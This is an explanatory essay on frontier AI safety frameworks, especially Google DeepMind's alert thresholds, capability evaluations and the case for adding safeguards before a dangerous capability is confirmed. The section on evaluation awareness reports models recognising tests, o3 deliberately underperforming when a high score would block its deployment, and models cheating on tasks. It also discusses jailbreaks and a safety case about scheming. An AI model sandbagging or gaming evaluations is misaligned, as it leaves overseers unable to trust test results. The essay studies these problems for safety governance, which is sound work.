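# Precautionary AI safeguards triggered by alert thresholds: rationale and critiques

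## How safety frameworks link safeguards to dangerous capabilities

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle models that could contribute to severe harm. "Frontier" means the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have it. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. (METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

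Some developers act earlier than this basic scheme requires, strengthening safeguards when tests suggest that a model is nearing a dangerous capability, before anyone has shown that the model has it. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on how the basic scheme works and how much its tests can show.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, describes the conditional promise behind these frameworks: if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can accept this promise, as can those who never expect them. Until a model has the capability, the promise requires little of the developer beyond testing.

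Developers have to test their models because models acquire abilities in training that developers often fail to foresee. Anthropic, writing around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, asked readers to imagine a car industry in which each new car had some chance of developing a dangerous ability, such as firing a rocket boost. Carmakers would then need a way to check every new car and a plan for handling the dangerous ones.

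The "if" half of the promise is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) describe how Google DeepMind identifies this level by tracing the paths through which a model could cause severe harm, then determining the minimum ability it would need to play a part. Definitions of severe harm differ by orders of magnitude. One early proposal referred to tens of thousands of deaths, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

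### The novice and the biological weapon

Biological weapons, which appear in most of the frameworks, are the clearest example. Someone with enough biological expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon today, but few people have that expertise, and hardly any of them want to build one. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and spotting mistakes at each stage, would increase the number of people able to try. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, the threshold is therefore the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success.

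The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with a stated baseline such as internet search. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices finish a hard laboratory task with a search engine, and 20 in 100 finish it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that recites textbook facts may sound alarming but give no uplift, because the novice could have read the textbook.

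The choice of baseline matters more than it seems to, because it affects how much uplift testers find. Anthropic, in its first policy, compared models with search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's second framework, as METR quotes it, takes as its baseline the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with each release. If testers compared each new model with whatever people can already use, including rivals nearly as good, the uplift would look small every time, however much the whole field had advanced.

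The ideal experiment for measuring how much a model helps people build a weapon would compare two groups of determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise. Both groups would get time, money and basic equipment and try to produce the weapon, but only one would have the model. Nobody can run that experiment because it could produce a real weapon, so testers use substitutes that are less realistic but faster and safer.

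The most realistic substitute for testing a dangerous task is to test a harmless one in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. One group, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, without human guidance, on five tasks that required manual skill and the use of unfamiliar equipment as well as book knowledge. This design is about as close to the ideal as a test can ethically get, but it is slow. The models were already more than half a year old when the paper came out in February 2026, which is a long time in this field.

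Other researchers leave the laboratory out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also used biology novices, but only for tasks on paper or on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with science backgrounds and some programming experience took on longer coding tasks. Dropping the human participants and questioning the model directly is cheaper still. The Carnegie Endowment primer called simple tests of this sort the most common kind in 2024. It also describes a cleverer way to write them, in which a human expert plays the part of the model and advises novices over chat, and the moments where the advice mattered most are then turned into quick test questions.

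All of these are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something harmful or help someone else do it. They measure what the model can do when testers try hard to elicit harmful behavior. Whether it would do the same for an ordinary user depends on the safeguards.

### Why a test score is indirect evidence

Most of these tests are deliberately easier than the real task. Answering questions about biology is only one part of making a weapon, and probably not the hardest. A model that scores badly is therefore unlikely to be a good adviser to someone making one. A model that scores well may still be unable to help with the harder parts, so a high score shows only that the developer can no longer rely on this test for reassurance.

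Because of this asymmetry, simple tests can quickly rule out a dangerous capability in a weak model. As models improve, they pass these tests, and the developer must either build harder ones or admit that it can no longer rule the capability out.

A test result suggesting that a model lacks a dangerous capability is reliable only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on them because it refuses, even if it knows the answers. Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR compared, therefore undertook to test models without the safety training that could hide what they know, on the assumption that attackers may get round that training or steal the model. Testers also add tools, better instructions and extra training on the task, but someone may later find a better method.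 *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks, without any change to the model itself. OpenAI now treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

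Tests can also overstate danger. A model may have seen the test questions, or similar ones, in its training data and repeat answers it could not work out for itself. A real attacker also faces obstacles that no question set includes, such as getting materials and finding somewhere to work. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups bent on extreme harm often fail. A model with a high score may therefore pose very little danger. A low score can understate the danger if the testers made too little effort or if the model behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested. The tests are still useful, but someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to judge what a score implies.

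### The two kinds of safeguard

Suppose the developer concludes that its model could indeed coach a novice. The "then" half of the promise has two parts.

Deployment safeguards are measures against misuse of a deployed model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use and ban accounts. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Developers hire people to attempt jailbreaks before release, a practice called red teaming.

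Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft and tampering. The first kind of safeguard depends on them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it on a private machine without filters or monitoring.

Failing to prevent misuse and failing to prevent theft call for different responses. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates this with a model that has dangerous biological capabilities. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it can withhold the model, even from its own staff. Theft is a harder problem because the weights already exist, so the paper advises securing them as well as possible and building no more models with such capabilities until security is good enough. This is one reason safeguards are hard to time. A developer can add a filter just before release,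 but it needs the security as soon as the dangerous model exists, which may be before testing is finished.

All twelve companies in METR's comparison promise some deployment safeguards, and eleven promise to secure model weights. The harder commitments are less common, with nine companies stating conditions for stopping a release, eight stating conditions for halting development, and only seven committing to properly eliciting model capabilities.

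To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, some developers write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is acceptably safe in a given use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual forms of argument. A developer can argue inability, meaning that the model could not coach the novice even if it tried, or control, meaning that the model could do so but the safeguards would stop the attempt. A further form, about whether the model itself would choose to do harm, matters less when the worry is a human attacker. An inability argument depends on test scores, with all the weaknesses above, so when scores rise the developer must either find better tests or switch to a control argument, which requires the safeguards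 to be in place already.

These documents are not equivalent to an aircraft certification. In September 2026, OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One reason it gave was that each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

### Where the frameworks came from

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes published "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al.). They argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life and use the results to make decisions about training, release and security. They wanted the tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that developers could see when a capability was approaching a dangerous level. They also warned against trusting the tests too much, since a company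 might release a risky model, believing it safe because it had passed.

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out what a company policy linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities should contain. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions at each higher level. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded models from low to critical in each area of risk and included forecasting to give the company time to prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024.

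Four days later, the practice spread beyond those three. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework and, in extreme cases, would not develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

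The promises were voluntary, and many are loosely worded. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries, the best, Anthropic's, got 34% and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Still, outsiders can check little when a framework uses phrases like "may consider". Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July, is the third revision since April (Anthropic, 2026). California and the European Union have since made frameworks part of their rules, so the wording matters more than it did in 2023.

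In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies commit to monitoring "how close" a model is to breaching a threshold and to having a process to follow when a model meets or exceeds it. The commitments include no further steps for a model that is close to the threshold but has not reached it.

The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards begin when tests indicate that a model is close to a dangerous capability. METR noted in 2023 that good policies need tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms, and that nobody could promise such tests. Governments face a similar problem, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and acting late may leave people exposed. Developers face the choice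 with every strong model, often with a release date already set. If tests suggest that the model might be able to coach a novice through a dangerous task, and proof either way could take months, the developer has to decide whether safeguards should wait for that proof.

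## What an alert threshold is and what it is not

Google places a second trigger, the alert threshold, below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for example, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

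Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines the term twice. In the main text, an alert threshold flags that a model may reach a CCL before Google's next critical capability assessment, a full round of testing against the thresholds. In the glossary, alert thresholds lie "marginally earlier than our CCLs", and crossing one means that a CCL may come "in the foreseeable future".

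The first definition is more useful because it includes a deadline. An alert is a forecast of what models may be able to do by the next assessment, and the model that triggers it may be harmless. Google's glossary describes the response plan that follows an alert as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL".

### From alert to response plan

Google starts with early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a CCL in particular attack scenarios. Testers give the model extra computing time and scaffolding (software that helps it work through long tasks) to bring out its full ability. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it really is to the CCL and what risk it poses, bringing in outside experts "as needed", and then writes a response plan.

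Google DeepMind says most response plans will center on deployment and security safeguards. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for every CCL that concerns misuse. This builds on the second level of a scale for protecting model weights from the research organization RAND, adding measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

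If Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL, the plan may instead include "updating the alert threshold", which here means raising it, and Google need not add any safeguard.

There can be good reasons to raise a threshold. If a set of hacking puzzles turns out to be much easier than a real attack, every new model will set off the alert, and Google won't learn which models are getting close to being capable of one. A higher threshold would fix this. But the people who raise it work for the company that wants to release the model, and if they raised it every time a model reached it, the alert would never lead to any action. Outsiders could tell a justified increase from one made to avoid the alert if Google published the old threshold, the new one and its reasons, but version 3.1 doesn't require it to.

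An alert does not make a model harder to release, either. Under version 3.1, if Google's assessment indicates that a model has reached none of its capability levels, the company deems the risk acceptable and may develop and deploy the model. It requires a safety case only once a model reaches a CCL, and calls for earlier safeguards "where appropriate". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google applies safeguards before models reach CCLs as part of its normal development, but the framework leaves the decision in each case to the company.

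### How the trigger changed over four versions

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned early warning evaluations with a "pass" condition that would flag an approaching CCL. The company introduced the term "alert threshold" in version 2.0, in February 2025, and had replaced that version with version 3.0 by September.

| Version | What sets off the alert | When Google tests | If safeguards are not ready |
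|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Passing a set of early warning evaluations | Aim: every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Google would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Reaching an alert threshold on those evaluations | "Regularly", and when a model may show an exceptional jump | The response plan may include a pause |
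| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same, but for AI research ability Google may use its own pace of progress | Before a new model's first external release, then after material gains | No pause mentioned at the alert stage |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Evaluation results, expert assessments or other information | Before a new model's first external release, then after gains that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | No pause mentioned at the alert stage |

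Version 1.0 uses effective compute as its measure. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is an imperfect guide to ability because a developer with better methods gets more out of the same calculation. Effective compute therefore combines model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and raw compute in one number. It combines them using scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how performance improves as these inputs grow. A company that triples its compute and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result has raised its effective compute sixfold.

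Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise in compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is about what one would expect if a developer enlarges the model and its training data in equal proportion, because training compute grows with the product of the two and the square root of 6 is about 2.45. The separate three-month limit covered fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training run. Fine-tuning can add a lot of ability with little compute, so the sixfold rule alone could miss these gains.

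Version 1.0 also set the size of the safety buffer, the gap between the alert and the CCL. Google wanted to be confident that its tests would trigger the alert before a model came within sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. This buffer was as long as the interval between tests. Suppose a model would reach the CCL at 600 units of effective compute, so the alert must fire by 100. If Google tests at 99 units and gets no alert, the next test comes at 594 units. The alert then fires with the model 1 percent short of the CCL.

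In this worst case, the warning arrives just before the danger, leaving no time to build safeguards. The pause made the scheme workable. In version 2.0, Google wrote only that a plan "may involve" a pause, and it removed that sentence from version 3.0 onward. Google still requires a safety case and internal approval before it releases a model that has reached a CCL, so it can stop deployment at that point, but it no longer mentions stopping when the alert fires.

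The testing schedule also became looser. Since version 3.0, Google has tied full assessments to events instead of fixed amounts of progress. This lets a sudden improvement prompt a test at once, but only if someone notices it. Under version 3.1, Google decides whether a full assessment is necessary based on factors such as a new model version's size and its scores on general benchmarks, sometimes with a light set of early warning tests. A model version that gained a dangerous skill without much change in its general scores might not get a full assessment.

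The biggest change is that an alert no longer has to be based on a test score. Google DeepMind first allowed alternatives for models that speed up AI research. In other areas, it assumes that outsiders may try harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than Google itself, so it can monitor whether its own work is accelerating. Version 3.1 allows alternatives to test scores for every alert threshold. Experts may notice things that a test score doesn't reflect, but without a numerical threshold, outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed it.

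### How large the buffer has to be

A buffer must cover the growth in ability before the next assessment, plus whatever ability testers failed to elicit at the last one. In points on a test:

buffer = growth per month × months between assessments + elicitation gap

On a hypothetical test, a score of 80 corresponds to the critical capability level (CCL). If scores rise by 3 points a month, Google assesses models every 4 months, and a skilled attacker can get a model to score 6 points higher than the testers do, the buffer is 3 × 4 + 6 = 18 points and the alert threshold is 80 − 18 = 62.

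Suppose a model scores 61 in January, just too low to trigger the alert, while its real ability is 67. By May its successor scores 73 and triggers the alert, with real ability at 79, one point below the CCL. A smaller buffer, with the alert at 70, would have failed because a model scoring 69 in January would not have triggered it, and real ability would have reached the CCL in less than two months.

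If growth doubles to 6 points a month, the buffer becomes 6 × 4 + 6 = 30 points and the alert has to come down to 50. The allowance for testing error stays at 6 points because faster growth doesn't necessarily make the testers less accurate. If Google leaves the alert at 62, a model with a real ability of 67 could score 61 in January and not trigger it. Its real ability would reach 80 in early March, but Google wouldn't find out until May, when it would be 91.

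Google could lower the alert threshold, or it could keep it at 62 and assess every two months, since 6 × 2 + 6 is again 18. Version 3.1 allows for both if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate. A lower threshold will catch more models that are far from the CCL. More frequent assessments take more of experts' time, and they are hard to speed up if the best evidence comes from laboratory trials that last for weeks.

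None of these figures includes time to respond. If new safeguards take two months to build and development continues meanwhile, the buffer needs to cover two more months of growth. It would then be 24 points at the slower pace and 42 at the faster one. The larger buffer is more than half the distance from the CCL to zero, so "marginally earlier" would not describe it well.

Real inputs are much harder to estimate. Abilities rise unevenly, and one new model can bring half a year's progress at once. The elicitation gap is the hardest input to estimate because it measures what the testers did not find. It is also uncertain which score, if any, corresponds to a CCL. Google DeepMind gives no figures for its current buffers, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation with real numbers.

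### Neighboring terms

An alert concerns how capable models may be by the next assessment, whereas a "cannot rule out" finding means the evidence does not exclude that the model being tested has already reached a capability threshold. The same invented test shows the difference. At the slower pace, a score from 62 to 73 sets off the alert, but even 6 hidden points would leave the model short of 80. From 74 to 79, the hidden points could take it to the CCL, so Google could not rule out that it was already there. At 80, the model has reached the CCL.

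Anthropic and OpenAI act on that kind of doubt. In Google's version 3.1, the words "cannot rule out" appear only once, with a different meaning, in the definition of a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches this level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The doubt here is about the harm, so a model could clearly have reached this level even if nobody knew whether it would ever do anything wrong.

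TCLs, which Google introduced in version 3.1, are easy to confuse with alert thresholds because both lie below the CCLs. Flynn and colleagues' announcement, which Google updated in April 2026, describes TCLs as a way to find "less extreme risks sooner", which does not make the difference much clearer. A TCL is a capability level in its own right. The one for CBRN concerns attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A model that has reached it can already help someone do damage on a smaller scale, whereas a model at an alert threshold may not be able to help anyone do damage at all.

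When a model reaches the CBRN TCL, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model externally, but it does not need the safety case that a CCL would require. Early warning evaluations also measure how near a model is to a TCL, but Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model can reach a TCL without any alert beforehand.

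### Three invented cases

A model might score 65 on a set of hacking exercises where the alert threshold is 62 and the CCL is 80. Experts might then look more closely and find that it solves short puzzles quickly but gets lost in any attack with several stages, and that better tools hardly help. The model has crossed the alert threshold, but Google can still rule out that it has reached the CCL. Google may add safeguards anyway or raise the alert threshold, and either would be consistent with version 3.1. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google reporting a similar result for that model, which was above the cyber alert threshold but below the CCL, with safeguards continuing.

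A second model scores 55 on chemistry questions, below an alert threshold of 62. Just before release, a tester finds a new way of prompting it that greatly improves its answers on some of the questions, but there is no time to try it on the rest. No test has triggered an alert, but nobody can say with confidence that the model is below the CCL, because the elicitation gap might be 6 points or 30. Version 3.1 lets Google use expert assessments, so it could treat the testers' doubts as an alert, but it does not have to. The rule for accepting risk covers a model whose assessment "indicates no T/CCL is reached" (meaning neither a TCL nor a CCL), and Google does not explain whether an inconclusive assessment is enough. A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out a capability would add safeguards here.

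In the third case, a model scores 60 in January and its successor, trained with a new method, scores 86 in May. The successor has passed both the alert threshold and the CCL between two assessments. Every test worked as intended, but the warning was missed because progress was faster than the buffer allowed for. Google can still hold back the release until it has a safety case, but it can't retroactively protect the weights, which may have existed for weeks with security meant for a less dangerous model.

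Better scaffolding around a model already in public use could also cause a jump like this. Version 3.1 ties full reassessment to new versions of a model, so Google would have to notice the change through its monitoring after release.

### Criticism of versions 1.0 and 3.1

Version 1.0 drew criticism within days. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) objected that Google described its testing plans without promising anything, and that it often wrote "aim" but never "commit". Google also had not tied test results to particular safeguards, so nobody could predict what an alert would lead to. Stein-Perlman also thought the CCLs were high, since six of the seven described abilities that would be a very big deal in themselves. One commenter guessed that existing defenses against jailbreaks were too weak even for models slightly below the biology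 thresholds.

A DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try out the framework and fix problems before making commitments, because the science was at an early stage. The employee added that Google had intended the three-month rule to cover models already in use, which the text had not made clear.

Trying a rule out first is reasonable when nobody knows how well the tests will work, but the later versions only partly fit that defense. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each misuse CCL and introduced a safety case for each model that reached one. Version 3.0 extended safety cases to large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research. The CBRN TCL now covers some models that are dangerous but below the CCL, the kind that worried the commenter. Yet Google dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals, the most precise part of version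 1.0, instead of turning them into commitments.

Alerts are still not tied to particular safeguards. In version 3.1, Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit future models, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a TCL or CCL. That is understandable, but it loses some of the lead time that an alert is supposed to provide.

A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomed the TCLs in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) because they prompt action before risks become severe. But the researcher called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague", since it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The wording creates this difficulty because what Google "cannot rule out" depends on how hard it looks and how much doubt it will tolerate. Depending on how cautious the assessor is, nearly every strong model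 could be judged to have reached the level, or hardly any.

In Google's CBRN definitions, the TCL and the CCL differ only in that the TCL concerns "significant" harm and the CCL "severe" harm. Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. This matters because only the CCL requires a safety case.

Before it introduced TCLs, Google used almost the same stealth wording in versions 2.0 and 3.0 to define an exploratory CCL. Version 3.0 expressly attached no conditions for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 added some, along with periodic assessments that include internal use, but left the definition as loose as before. In July 2026, version 3.1 was still the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. Google now assesses models against TCLs and CCLs separately, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

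The GovAI researcher also found that the new governance section lacked detail, because it does not name who can block a deployment or explain what happens when teams disagree. Under version 2.0, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council were to review and approve the response plan after an alert. Google removed their names in version 3.0 and has not restored them. The current framework also does not identify who has to agree to raise an alert threshold.

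## The argument for acting before a capability is confirmed

A developer that adds safeguards at an alert threshold pays for protection against a model that may turn out to be harmless. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Tests cannot settle in time whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.
2. A model's usable ability can grow after release, through better tools and prompting.
3. Safeguards take months to build and test.
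4. The possible harm is severe, and some of it is irreversible.
5. Early safeguards cost little by comparison, and the developer can withdraw them.

If all five hold, the developer should start on safeguards while the evidence is still unclear. But some are weaker than others, and some hold only for certain kinds of model or safeguard.

### Whether tests can settle the question in time

Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the most realistic laboratory trials take weeks. A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien warns policymakers that such a model could deliberately underperform on capability tests (sandbagging) and so look less dangerous than it is.

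Models are getting better at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts of tests and real use and asked them which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

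Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. They leave open whether models act on what they recognize.

Some models recognize, at least occasionally, that they are being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through the part of its training meant to make it more capable. On tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), the share of runs in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on ordinary capability tests. That seems reassuring for dangerous-capability tests, since they are also capability tests.

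In one test, researchers gave o3 a quiz in which it learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of runs, up from 1.7 percent at the end of its capability training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, o3's reasoning about being tested no longer increased over training. Safety frameworks create much the same incentive as the original quiz, since a high score on a dangerous-capability test can delay a model's release. For now, testers can run a test many times and take the best result, but that would stop working if a model underperformed every time.

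The strongest evidence against worrying that models recognize tests comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so they looked less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

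On this evidence, recognizing a test has little effect by itself, and the resulting errors tend to be on the side of caution. However, Hsu and Arnesen studied what agents choose to do, while an alert threshold depends on what a model can do. A model can also easily infer the purpose of a hundred questions about pathogens.

The result may not hold for newer models either. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but this sort of change would make older reassurance out of date.

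It is hard to track the trend by reading models' written reasoning. Anthropic found that its Mythos model more often mentioned being tested than its predecessors did, The Information reported. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, against 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Such a fall could mean that a model thinks less about tests or that it has stopped writing the thought down. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests of o3, reasoning about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent between the end of capability training and release, and they could not yet tell which explanation was right.

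Developers can also make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers remove identifying details from real conversations and replay them with a new model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training and use, as well as adversarial audits. These methods are good at showing how a model will treat ordinary users. They are less useful for finding out whether it could coach someone through making a weapon, because users rarely ask for that in ordinary conversations.

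Testers could miss abilities even in a model that answered every question honestly, so the premise doesn't depend on a model recognizing that it is being tested. Developers need an answer when a model is close to a threshold, but tests often can't show in time whether the model has crossed it.

### Ability that arrives after release

People can learn to do more with a model without changing its weights. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and adding scaffolding, and estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same gain as each one. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Google's first framework aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in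 effective compute, so a single good technique found after release could match most of the growth between two rounds of tests.

Google DeepMind gives models extra tools and computing time in its tests, which allows for some of this, but only for techniques that its testers can foresee.

Test results also go out of date because the developer keeps improving its models. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, any model built before the next round of tests will stay below the CCL. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, question how long such reassurance lasts. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and self-knowledge to do severe harm covertly. Some of those abilities also make a product more useful,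 so the developer is working to add abilities that would undermine its argument. The reviewers want developers to state in each safety case what observed behavior would invalidate it.

A company running a model on its own servers largely doesn't need to predict new techniques, provided that it notices them when they appear and has safeguards ready to tighten. A company that has published the weights can't monitor use or tighten safeguards in this way, because people can run the model on their own machines. The premise that developers must predict new techniques is therefore much stronger for open models than for hosted ones.

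### How long safeguards take

Making a filter reliable takes longer than switching it on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks aimed at weapons information. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat a prototype. It held up well, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic had to build and test another version.

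Security work involves hiring, background checks and changes to how staff access the model weights, none of which a company can do in the week before a release. Reviewing a safety case, the argument that a model is safe, also takes time. Barrett and colleagues needed six people, working about one day a week for three months, to review one.

These figures come from first attempts, though. Once a company has a working filter for biology, it can fit the same filter to its next model much faster, and it could keep the filter in reserve until a test showed that it was needed. This weakens the premise for familiar dangers, but not for security or for dangers new to the company. And a company with a tested filter in reserve has already acted early, since it has done most of the work and delayed only turning the filter on.

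### Harm that cannot be undone, and safeguards that can

If a model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, its developer can withdraw a hosted version within hours but can't recall weights that a thief has copied or that thousands of people have downloaded.

Severe harm may still be very unlikely, and with enough imagination people can connect almost any technology to a catastrophe. Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, and Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security if the company judges that those benefits outweigh the risks.

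One economic argument for caution doesn't require assuming the worst. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when its value was uncertain. Developing the land now gives up the chance to decide with what is learned later, so waiting has value even for someone who is indifferent to risk. An AI developer deciding whether to publish model weights is in the same position if it expects better evidence soon. If the tests are never going to improve, the developer learns nothing by waiting and this part of the argument fails.

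Early safeguards are the better choice only if their drawbacks are smaller and easier to reverse than the harm they are meant to prevent. Narrow filters meet this condition quite well because the developer can loosen them in a day. Their cost and the number of requests they refuse vary a good deal between designs.

Some of that burden falls on people who had no say, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions resemble an attacker's. Safeguards that a company could withdraw may also stay for years, because an employee who loosens a filter may get the blame if something goes wrong, while few people will ever hear about the questions it blocked. Setting a review date would help, and so would starting with measures that users hardly notice, such as closer monitoring of conversations about pathogens. But withholding a whole model would be hard to defend as a small burden, because it deprives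 every user of everything the model can do.

### What follows if a premise fails

| If this premise is false | A developer could reasonably |
|---|---|
| Tests cannot settle the question in time | Finish testing, then add safeguards only to models that have the capability |
| Ability can grow after release | Judge the model once, as it stands, with a margin for testing error only |
| Safeguards take months | Wait until it can no longer rule the capability out, then switch the safeguards on |
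| The harm is severe and partly irreversible | Release the model, watch for misuse and fix problems as they appear |
| Early safeguards are cheap and reversible | Answer a weak warning with more testing, and add safeguards only on stronger evidence |

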